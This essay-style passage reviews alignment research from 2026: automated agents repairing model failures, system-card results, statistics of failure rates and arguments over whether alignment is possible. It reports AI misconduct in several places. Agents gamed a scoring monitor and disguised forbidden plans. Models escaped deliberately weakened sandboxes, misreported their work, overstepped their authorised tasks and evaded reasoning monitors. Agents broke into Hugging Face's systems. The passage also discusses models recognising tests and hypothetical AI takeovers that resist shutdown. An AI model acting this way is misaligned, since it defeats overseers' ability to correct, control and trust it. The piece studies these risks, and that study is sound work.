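| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and sent the trained model to a separate program for scoring. The agents could see each other's results. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions.

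Three to five public tests measured each failure. The score for each test was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed, so a model that went from 60% to 80% closed half of it. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower than the ordinary average when progress is uneven. For example, closing 80%, 20% and 10% of the gap on three tests gives an ordinary average of 37% but a geometric mean of 25%. A method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall. The scoring program also rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

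Scores rose on all ten failures. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so running five for the full 48 hours cost about $960, plus the cost of training.

### Whether the repairs hold outside the tests

A method can raise a score without changing how the model behaves elsewhere, so Chen and colleagues hid one test for each failure from the agents. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden test in all ten cases. They also used Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI tests another for misbehavior by engaging it in invented situations over several turns of conversation. The repaired models did better on almost every failure and at almost every conversation length. The same methods also improved models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

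They needed several different tests to get this result. When the agents optimised a single test, the improvement did not carry over to others.

The agents only partly corrected the failures, as "mitigate" in the paper's title suggests. In two runs on sycophancy that served as comparisons for other experiments, they closed 23% and 29% of the gap to a perfect score. A revised version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), drops "reliably" from the title and limits the claim to failures that researchers already know how to measure.

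In a more ambitious trial, Claude Sonnet 5 had to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set contained about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is impressive for so little data, but the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the score.

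Anthropic acknowledges that such audits are only proxies for real-world misalignment, and that nobody tested whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. The missing test is a serious gap for a commercial developer, because companies continue to train their models for capability.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people for ideas. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

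The comparison gives the agents an advantage. People submitted an idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and improved them as they went. The best of 150 noisy scores is also likely to be partly due to luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the safety score and passed the capability check, so the agents had little to beat. Chen and colleagues accept that this isn't a direct comparison and suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for methods, and people then refine those methods.

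Starting the agents from a human idea didn't help either. In 30 runs that began this way, the agents did about as well as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction.

Some of the agents cheated, and a monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Others built training data that imitated a test, or disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewing program would approve it. None of the cheating methods the monitor caught became a reported result, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

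*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a more worrying possibility, in which automated researchers produce work that looks right to people and to other agents but contains a critical error, and developers then trust a system they should not. This could happen even if no agent was trying to deceive anyone, because much alignment research involves judgements that no test can score, such as whether an argument for a system's safety is convincing.

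The method may also get slower as failures become harder to see. The agents could try 150 methods because each took only half an hour of training and a quick test. If a failure appeared only after an AI had worked for two days, five agents would need 60 days just to observe each of 150 repaired models once. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback comes sooner, though they don't say that alignment would stop improving.

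### What developers report about their newest models

Companies publish a system card with each major model, a document that describes its abilities, risks and test results. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards. One of its tests put models in more than 1,800 situations inside a sandbox, a closed environment that is supposed to keep a program away from other systems. Anthropic had weakened the sandbox on purpose, and most tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of situations in which each model used files or credentials from outside:

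| Model | Share of situations |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The fall from 39% to 3.1% is far too large to be due to chance. The difference between Opus 5.5, released in September, and Mythos 5.2 is about four situations, which is too small to be meaningful. None of these figures measures the rate in ordinary use, where few tasks require an escape and sandboxes are designed to prevent one.

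Anthropic rates the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. In July, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 had described the alignment risk from an earlier model, Fable 5, as "very low". In its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cited "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The company therefore became less confident while its models improved on the sandbox test. These ratings are judgements based on many kinds of evidence, not calculations from a formula. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the November card in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with "low" but called such risk assessments "a function of vibes".

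OpenAI reported less encouraging results in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which it published on 17 November with the release of GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol. According to the passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models did about as well as September's GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because as models become more capable, alignment gets harder and tests become more misleading.

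### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI did not make GPT-6.1 Astra public between those two releases. It had planned to launch the model in October, but said on 28 September that it had shelved it. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond its authorized tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

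Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had improved in another respect. It was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult, and OpenAI had to choose between persistence and staying within authorised limits. An AI scheduler with the same fault might change a driver's shift to prevent late deliveries, even after finding that it lacks permission, and then leave the change out of its report.

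Earlier the same month, OpenAI had presented GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model, with particular gains in staying within its authorised scope. The next version was worse at this, so an alignment gain in one model doesn't automatically carry over to the next. But OpenAI found the problem before release and released a different model seven weeks later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) adds that the company had paused training of its most capable systems after security incidents, and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

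### Agents that broke into another company

In the most serious of these incidents, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the break-in a week later. It then deactivated the unreleased model, isolated its test environments more strictly and added monitoring. OpenAI also paused some of its frontier training for two weeks.

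OpenAI then built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards used in released products, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Monitoring also improved. In September, an agent that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, although OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the training run.

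### How much a perfect score proves

A result of 0% doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. Suppose that a model fails on a share p of inputs, and that n independent trials produce no failure. The chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance drops to 5%:

1. Set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Take natural logarithms: n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

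A system that has no failures in 100 trials could still have a failure rate of up to about 3%. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 0.1%, which is ten bad actions a day for a scheduler that takes 10,000 actions a day. Showing that the scheduler takes fewer than one bad action a year would require about 11 million trials without a failure.

The trials must also be independent. If the company runs 300 situations ten times each, it has 3,000 results, but whether the scheduler fails may depend almost entirely on the situation. If so, the bound for a new situation is closer to 3/300, or 1%.

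Even 11 million trials would cover only situations like those tested. A company that tested its scheduler in summer would learn nothing about how it handles ice. This is how the statistical barrier Agarwal described arises in practice. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that the company can't put a model in every possible environment. OpenAI also observes models in real use, though serious failures may be too rare to show up there. In addition, it gives auditing agents a lot of computing power to search for ways to make a model misbehave. Those audits have found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that were blocking their progress, and made up records to replace lost ones without telling the user. Such a search can find failures that random sampling would miss, but when it finds none, the 3/n rule doesn't apply, because the trials aren't random.

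### Models that recognise a test

A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. In Anthropic's November assessment, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being in a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic said this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. GPT-6.2 Astra likewise showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, which had already shown far more than GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts include only visible signs, so the true rates may be higher.

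Apollo Research, an independent organisation that tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it measured "do not provide substantial evidence" about whether the model is aligned, as Transformer reported. Low rates are weak evidence if a model can tell when it is being tested. Suppose that a scheduler recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Of 3,000 clean trials, only 300 are evidence of how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real, so the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour in real situations rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognises every test, the trials provide no bound.

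Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model behave better. OpenAI compared tests with similar cases in real use, and found that models which reason a lot about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in tests. Its experiments suggest that this is partly because of what a model thinks the test is for. A model that takes a warning to be part of a puzzle may try to get past it. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models. But developers can't correct for recognition by assuming that models fail more often in real use than in tests.

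### Theorems or training faults

None of these failures looks like a consequence of the halting problem. The reports on GPT-6.1 Astra and the Hugging Face break-in describe nothing like HaltHarm, whose harmful act waits for an arbitrary computation to end. The theorems also apply equally to every version of a model, so they can't explain why Mythos 5 left its sandbox about twelve times as often as Mythos 5.2.

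NP-hardness doesn't explain the failures either. The agents at Hugging Face went wrong because they were capable enough to find an action that their developers had failed to rule out, not because they ran out of time to find the best one.

More ordinary causes fit better. Training that rewards a model for finishing tasks can teach it to treat restrictions as obstacles. Instructions can also be ambiguous. OpenAI describes an agent that was told not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to cover them too. A badly isolated test environment gives an agent access to systems it should never reach. Developers can work on all of these causes by changing the training, the wording or the permissions.

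The theorems don't imply a minimum failure rate for any particular model, so they don't show that the remaining 3.1% is impossible to train away. The Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 figures are nearly the same, which might mean that progress has stalled, but two models are too few to tell.

The results on verification are more relevant to test recognition. A model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested is like the scheduler with the secret password, except that it misbehaves when it sees no sign of a test. As with the password, developers can in principle look for this behaviour in the weights. Anthropic's evidence for Mythos 5.2 includes interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a network, but nobody has shown that this can reliably detect such a model.

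Good test results don't refute the theorems, and the debates that Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues held couldn't confirm theirs. The repair experiments do count against the separate claim that work on alignment achieves nothing. In small models, a few days of automated work reduced but did not eliminate failures that researchers can already measure.

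## Whether anything short of a guarantee is enough

Developers can lower an AI's failure rate without proving that it is zero. Some writers think a lower failure rate isn't enough for a very powerful AI, and conclude that alignment is impossible or that nobody should build such a system. Neither conclusion follows directly. Surgeons can't guarantee that an operation will succeed, but they still operate, because the patient may be worse off without it. And someone can oppose building a very powerful AI soon while believing that people could eventually align one.

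### The claim that partial safety is no safety

Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *Uncontrollability of AI* that people can make AI safer but never completely safe. He doesn't think that is enough when humanity's survival is at stake, where "there is no such thing as partial safety".

Yampolskiy considers only the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a method that could control this system could also control weaker ones. That is a good reason to look for a solution to the hardest case, but if there is none, easier cases may still have one. He accepts this for a program that plays noughts and crosses, and leaves the cases in between for later work. He expects technical progress to lead to the hardest case eventually, so he thinks solving an easier one only delays the problem.

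Part of his argument concerns what "control" means. Suppose a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop:

| Kind of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway |
| Implicit | Pulls over at the first safe place |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop |
| Delegated | Had already stopped at a gym, because it thinks the passenger needs exercise |

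Yampolskiy argues that people in charge of an AI may give it contradictory or malicious orders, and that if the AI is in charge, people have lost control. He concludes that no arrangement offers both control and safety. But the second and third rows of his example lie between these extremes. A car that refuses to stop in the middle of a motorway still obeys its passenger's other orders. Similarly, a delivery company needs to be able to correct its scheduler and switch it off, but doesn't need it to obey an order to speed past a school.

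Yampolskiy also complains that researchers assume the control problem is solvable although nobody has proved it. That is true, but engineers usually prove that they can build something by building it. He quotes Yudkowsky's reply that a claim of impossibility covers every possible design, so a single working design would refute it.

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, list more than 40 limits that might apply to AI, and sort them into five types:

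| Type | Where the limit comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | No program or formal system can settle every question | Rice's theorem |
| Indistinguishability | Different causes produce the same data | Inferring preferences from behaviour |
| Induction | Many theories fit a limited amount of experience | No learning method beats the others on average over all possible problems |
| Trade-offs | Goals conflict | Arrow's theorem, that no way of combining people's rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions |
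| Intractability | An answer takes too much time or memory | Working out ethics from the bottom up |

The survey concludes that limits of the first type rule out 100% guarantees of security. Even this is too broad, because Rice's theorem doesn't stop engineers from proving that a particular chip multiplies correctly. The survey is more careful about individual results. It cites Yampolskiy's own work for the uncontrollability of AI, but marks that result as proved without full rigour and only "under degenerate conditions".

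### How small risks add up

Yampolskiy's argument about the stakes is stronger. If one failure could be final, even a tiny failure rate matters, because an AI makes so many decisions. If each decision has an independent chance p of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in n decisions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, or about 1 − e⁻ᵖⁿ when p is small.

| Failure rate per decision | Chance of a failure in a million decisions | Chance of a failure in a billion decisions |
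|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 63% | Practically 100% |
| One in a billion | 0.1% | 63% |
| One in a trillion | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

A scheduler that makes 10,000 decisions a day makes a million in 100 days. If 1,000 companies each used a copy, the copies would make a billion decisions in the same time. If 99% of those decisions were safe, each company would still see about 100 failures a day, which is far too many if any one of them could be impossible to recover from.

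A risk that is never zero doesn't have to end in catastrophe, because the total risk also depends on whether the yearly risk stays the same. A 1% chance of catastrophe every year adds up to a 63% chance over a century. But if people learn from near misses and halve the risk each year, the total never reaches 2%, however long the AI runs.

### Where a limit of one in a billion comes from

*The Alignment Trap* sets a limit of one in a billion on an AI's alignment error, the share of inputs on which it acts unsafely. Yao starts from the F–N curve, which safety engineers use to decide how often an accident that kills N people may happen. The rule is F × N^α ≤ k, where F is the accident's frequency, k is a constant, and α is at least 1.

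Suppose people will accept an accident that kills ten people once a century. If α is 1, they will accept an accident that kills 10,000 only once in 100,000 years. If α is 2, which gives large disasters extra weight, they will accept it only once in 100 million years. Yao assumes that a more capable AI could do more damage, so people will accept only a smaller probability of catastrophe and the AI must make fewer errors.

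A simple example gives the same limit. If people will accept a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over a million decisions, and every unsafe decision is a catastrophe, the failure rate can be at most about one in a billion per decision.

Yao also claims to prove that the permitted error falls to zero as capability grows. The proof only works if the possible damage grows without limit, but an AI can't kill more people than exist. With eight billion people and α set to 1, the rule in the example would allow one extinction every 80 billion years. That limit is extremely strict, and counting future generations would make it stricter, but it still permits some error.

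The proof also fails to rule out that small errors carry no risk of catastrophe, because it assumes only that more error never means less risk. For example, if a mechanical lock kept a van's doors shut whenever the van was moving, the scheduler could get 1% of its door commands wrong without opening the doors at speed. As long as the lock worked, the company wouldn't need a better scheduler, however little risk it was willing to take.

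Most unsafe acts aren't catastrophes. Yao calls an act unsafe if it does any harm, and catastrophic only if the harm passes a threshold. If one unsafe act in 1,000 is catastrophic, a limit of one catastrophe per billion decisions allows one unsafe act per million decisions.

### Linked failures and second chances

The compounding formula assumes that failures are independent. Suppose instead that a model has a one-in-a-million chance of having a fault that makes all its decisions fail, and that it never fails without the fault. Each decision still has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, but the chance of at least one failure in a million decisions is also one in a million, instead of the 63% the formula gives. For the same failure rate, linking failures in this way makes a disaster less likely but much bigger, because all the decisions fail together.

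The argument from compounding also assumes that every failure is final. Suppose a scheduler fails once in a million decisions, and monitoring catches and reverses 999 of every 1,000 failures. Then only one decision in a billion does lasting harm. If that is the company's limit, it can use a scheduler a thousand times less reliable than it would need without monitoring, provided the monitoring doesn't fail for the same reasons as the scheduler. But monitoring helps only if there is time to act and the harm is reversible. It can help when a van has taken the wrong road, because a dispatcher can recall it, but not when the van has already killed a pedestrian.

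### The comparison with aircraft

Engineers point out that people already trust their lives to systems that nobody has proved perfect. OpEdNews cites an engineer who helped review the Apollo programme's code. He said his team found subtle bugs that had never caused trouble because those parts of the code never ran.

Aviation regulators expect any failure that would destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can confirm this by flying one aircraft, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Designers reach the figure by combining parts that are each less reliable than that. Suppose an aircraft can fly with any one of its three hydraulic systems, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing in a given hour. If the failures are independent, all three fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours.

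Safeguards sometimes aren't independent. In 1989 a fan disc burst in the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10, and the fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems. The crash killed 112 people. Investigators could still study the wreckage, and engineers could change other aircraft to keep the same thing from happening again.

AI safeguards may be even more likely to fail together. If five monitors each miss one dangerous action in 1,000 and their failures are independent, all five will miss the same action only once in a million billion. But if the monitors are copies of one model, they may all miss the same actions, in which case using five is no safer than using one.

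Unlike a hydraulic pipe, an AI may also work against its safeguards. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports on lectures given in Toronto in November by Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed AI debate. He said that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to tests, and that one trying to escape control could recruit human allies. If a government then tried to shut it down, the public might not know whether the AI, a technology company or the government itself had caused the crisis.

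Reversing some failures might be possible but too damaging. In Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines that AI systems disable American air traffic control for weeks and then take over the internet to keep people from shutting them down. Shutting down the internet to stop them could cost tens of trillions of dollars, and thousands or even millions of people might die as supply chains collapsed.

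These scenarios are hypothetical, but the break-in at Hugging Face really happened, and people recovered from it. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that it followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main differences were that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles and weren't trying to take over completely. The incident shows that agents can cause serious trouble together, but not how much harder it would be to stop agents that resisted.

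The comparison with aircraft can also support stricter rules. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, Russell says that nobody may sell an aeroplane until it meets safety requirements, and that AI companies should face the same barrier. He is asking for strong evidence of safety before release, which makes sense only if developers can obtain such evidence.

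Russell has also compared AI with nuclear power. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) quotes him as saying that European nuclear plants must keep their risk of failure below one in 10 million a year. Some engineers at AI companies have told him they put the risk of human extinction at 60% or 70%. He concluded that the industry was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". That factor is too high, since 70% is only seven million times the nuclear limit. The two figures also aren't directly comparable, because the nuclear limit is for one year, while the engineers were guessing about the outcome of a whole technology. Still, a risk anywhere near their guesses would be far above what any other industry is allowed to impose on the public.

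### When aligned systems cause harm together

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that developers should stop looking for a once-and-for-all solution. The paper claims that alignment has no fixed target, that nobody could guarantee alignment even if it had one, and that alignment wouldn't be enough anyway.

The first claim is partly about people's values, which differ, change over time and may change because of AI. It is also about hindsight. Suppose an AI in 2000 had invented the transformer, exactly as its developers wanted. If transformers later did great harm, anyone who judged only by results would have to call the AI misaligned, although nobody could have foreseen the harm. Großmann therefore wants people to judge an AI against a target they set in advance.

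To support the second claim, Großmann cites proofs that checking programs and neural networks is undecidable or intractable, but accepts that the proofs concern the worst case and that developers may succeed at narrow tasks. "Not solvable" in the title therefore means only that nobody can guarantee alignment in open-ended use.

Großmann also answers the objection that approximate alignment is good enough, arguing that rare failures add up over millions of uses, that one failure can spread if an AI copies itself, and that competition may gradually favour less aligned systems. These are real concerns, but the paper doesn't estimate how often failures happen or how many would be tolerable. It therefore shows that a low failure rate may not be enough, but doesn't show that every achievable rate would be too high.

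The third claim doesn't depend on computability. Fifty companies could each have a well-aligned scheduler that didn't know about the others, and an old bridge could still collapse because their 50 vans crossed at once and were too heavy for it. Großmann gives a real example of a harmful feedback loop in software that predicts crime. If the software sends more police to one district, they observe more crime there, and the new data lead the software to send even more police. This can happen even if the police record crime accurately wherever they go.

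In another study that Großmann cites, groups of AI agents met business goals better than single agents did but scored worse on ethics. Großmann acknowledges that none of the group studies showed that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. Some of the harm may therefore have come from faults the agents already had.

Großmann recommends that developers and governments:

- keep checking how AI affects society after its release, instead of relying on a single certificate;
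- simulate how AI agents cooperate and compete, and test whether rules and penalties keep them from overusing shared resources;
- plan a joint response for institutions that AI could overwhelm, such as public bodies that accept comments or applications from anyone;
- hold people responsible for the agents they deploy or supply with resources.

These measures suit harm that builds up slowly enough for people to notice and respond. They offer much less protection against a single irreversible failure, because monitoring after release would detect it too late.

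### What researchers base their judgements on

Yampolskiy relies more on computability than most other prominent pessimists do. Großmann uses it for one claim out of three.

Remmelt Ellen and Forrest Landry also mention limits on computation, but their main argument is about selection. They consider an AI that no longer needs people and makes its own replacement parts. To keep it safe, a control system would have to detect its effects on the world, predict their consequences and correct the harmful ones. They argue that no control system could follow more than a small part of those effects, and that any component that happened to create the conditions it needed would spread. Machines and people need different conditions (making silicon chips, for instance, takes temperatures above 1,400°C), so the planet would eventually become unfit for people.

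This argument includes no timescale or probability. Selection also requires copies that differ, and an AI could compare each copy of its software with the original and discard any that had changed. This would be harder with factories and mines. The argument also doesn't apply to an AI that still depends on people for its parts.

Russell doubts that people can say exactly what they want. The Information interviewed him in October 2026 for *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Ukrainian news site's summary of the interview, he called perfect alignment unattainable and said he regretted introducing the term "value alignment" in 2014. He compares developers who give a powerful AI a fixed goal to King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat.

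Russell is less pessimistic about the technical problem than the headline suggests, since he has proposed another design. ERR Novaator's *TI pioneer* describes it as an AI that is never completely certain of its goal and, when it lacks knowledge, acts in the interests of humanity as a whole. In NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, he raises the broader question of how people could keep power forever over something more powerful than themselves. That question would remain even if computers could solve every NP-hard problem quickly.

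In Persuasion's *AI Alignment Is Impossible*, Matt Lutz treats alignment as a question about motives. He writes that AI will spare humanity only if it can't kill everyone or chooses not to. Companies are working hard to make AI more capable, so he expects people's survival to depend on whether it cares about them. He fears that it would treat people the way people treat bats. His example is a sewage pipe in Washington that burst after repairs were long delayed, partly because the work might have harmed an endangered species of bat. Most people find that reason absurd, and that worries him. But the repairs were still delayed, so a powerful group can sometimes protect a weaker one even when it suffers badly for it.

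Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect disaster but don't claim that alignment is impossible in principle. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both work, says in *The Problem* (2024) that smarter-than-human AI would cause "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone built it this decade. Großmann quotes the institute's demand that people stop developing AI until they have solved alignment, which implies that alignment is solvable. Yampolskiy notes that Yudkowsky has distinguished a mathematical proof of impossibility from "I can't see any way to do that", and has said that he always meant the second.

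Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. His reasons are that current training methods produce models that act to get high scores, and that some models penalised for cheating learn to cheat more cleverly. He doesn't think anyone can yet count on any proposed remedy, but he thinks slowing down and taking precautions would reduce the risk.

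In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". He says choosing between the considered values of Claude 3 Opus and those of an average person would be a close call. He is still very worried about future models, so he doesn't take good behaviour today as evidence that the problem is nearly solved.

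Other researchers are less alarmed. Sarah Erfani of the University of Melbourne told Mint that she doesn't expect "doom and gloom in the next five years", though she wants more work now on finding and fixing vulnerabilities.

Russell told NDTV that more than 1,000 researchers at leading AI companies had signed a letter warning of an enormous risk to humanity. So many signatures show that the worry isn't confined to a few critics outside the industry. But unlike a survey, a letter can't show what share of researchers agree, because those who disagree don't sign.
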